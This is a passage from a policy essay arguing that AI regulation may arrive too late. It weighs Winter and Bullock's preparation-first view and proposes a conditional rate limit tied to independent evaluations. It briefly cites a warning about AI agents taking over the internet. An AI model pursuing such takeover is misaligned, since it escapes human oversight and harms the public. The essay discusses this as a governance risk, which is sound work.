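The most serious objection is that regulation may come too late. If Congress passed a law in March 2027, the agency took six months to write the rules, and hiring and training staff took another year, the agency would be ready in September 2028. By then, models would have gained 21 index points at the recent pace, about the gap between GPT-4o and o3, or 42 at twice that pace. If Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI agents taking over the internet is right, the danger would arrive at least a year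 before the agency was ready.

Winter and Bullock recognise that if transformative AI were imminent, preparation might no longer be enough and a substantive response could become necessary. But they published their essay in April 2026, months before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. They also don't say exactly what evidence should trigger that response. Without agreement on this, policymakers could treat every new warning as another reason to gather more information.

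Delaying regulation can also remove options, since no later law can recall weights that have been published or stolen. Winter and Bullock support better security for this reason, which also favours an early rule requiring developers to test a frontier model before releasing its weights. This would restrict companies slightly while leaving the government more choices later.

They don't propose broader emergency powers because they worry, with good reason, that new powers could help a government punish its opponents. But leaving powers undefined is also risky, because a government may act anyway, as the US government did in June 2026 with an order that led Anthropic to shut off two models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. A narrow power with published criteria and a quick appeal would probably be harder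 to abuse than a secret order.

A conditional limit is a reasonable compromise. Legislators could pass the invented statute's rate limit now but leave it inactive until independent evaluators reported that a leading developer had gained more than 20 points in a year. The limit would then take effect 30 days later unless the legislature voted to stop it. Companies would lose little if progress stayed at 14 points a year, and the government wouldn't have to write a law during an emergency. The evaluators would need access to the companies' internal models from the start, because public scores could show the acceleration months too late.
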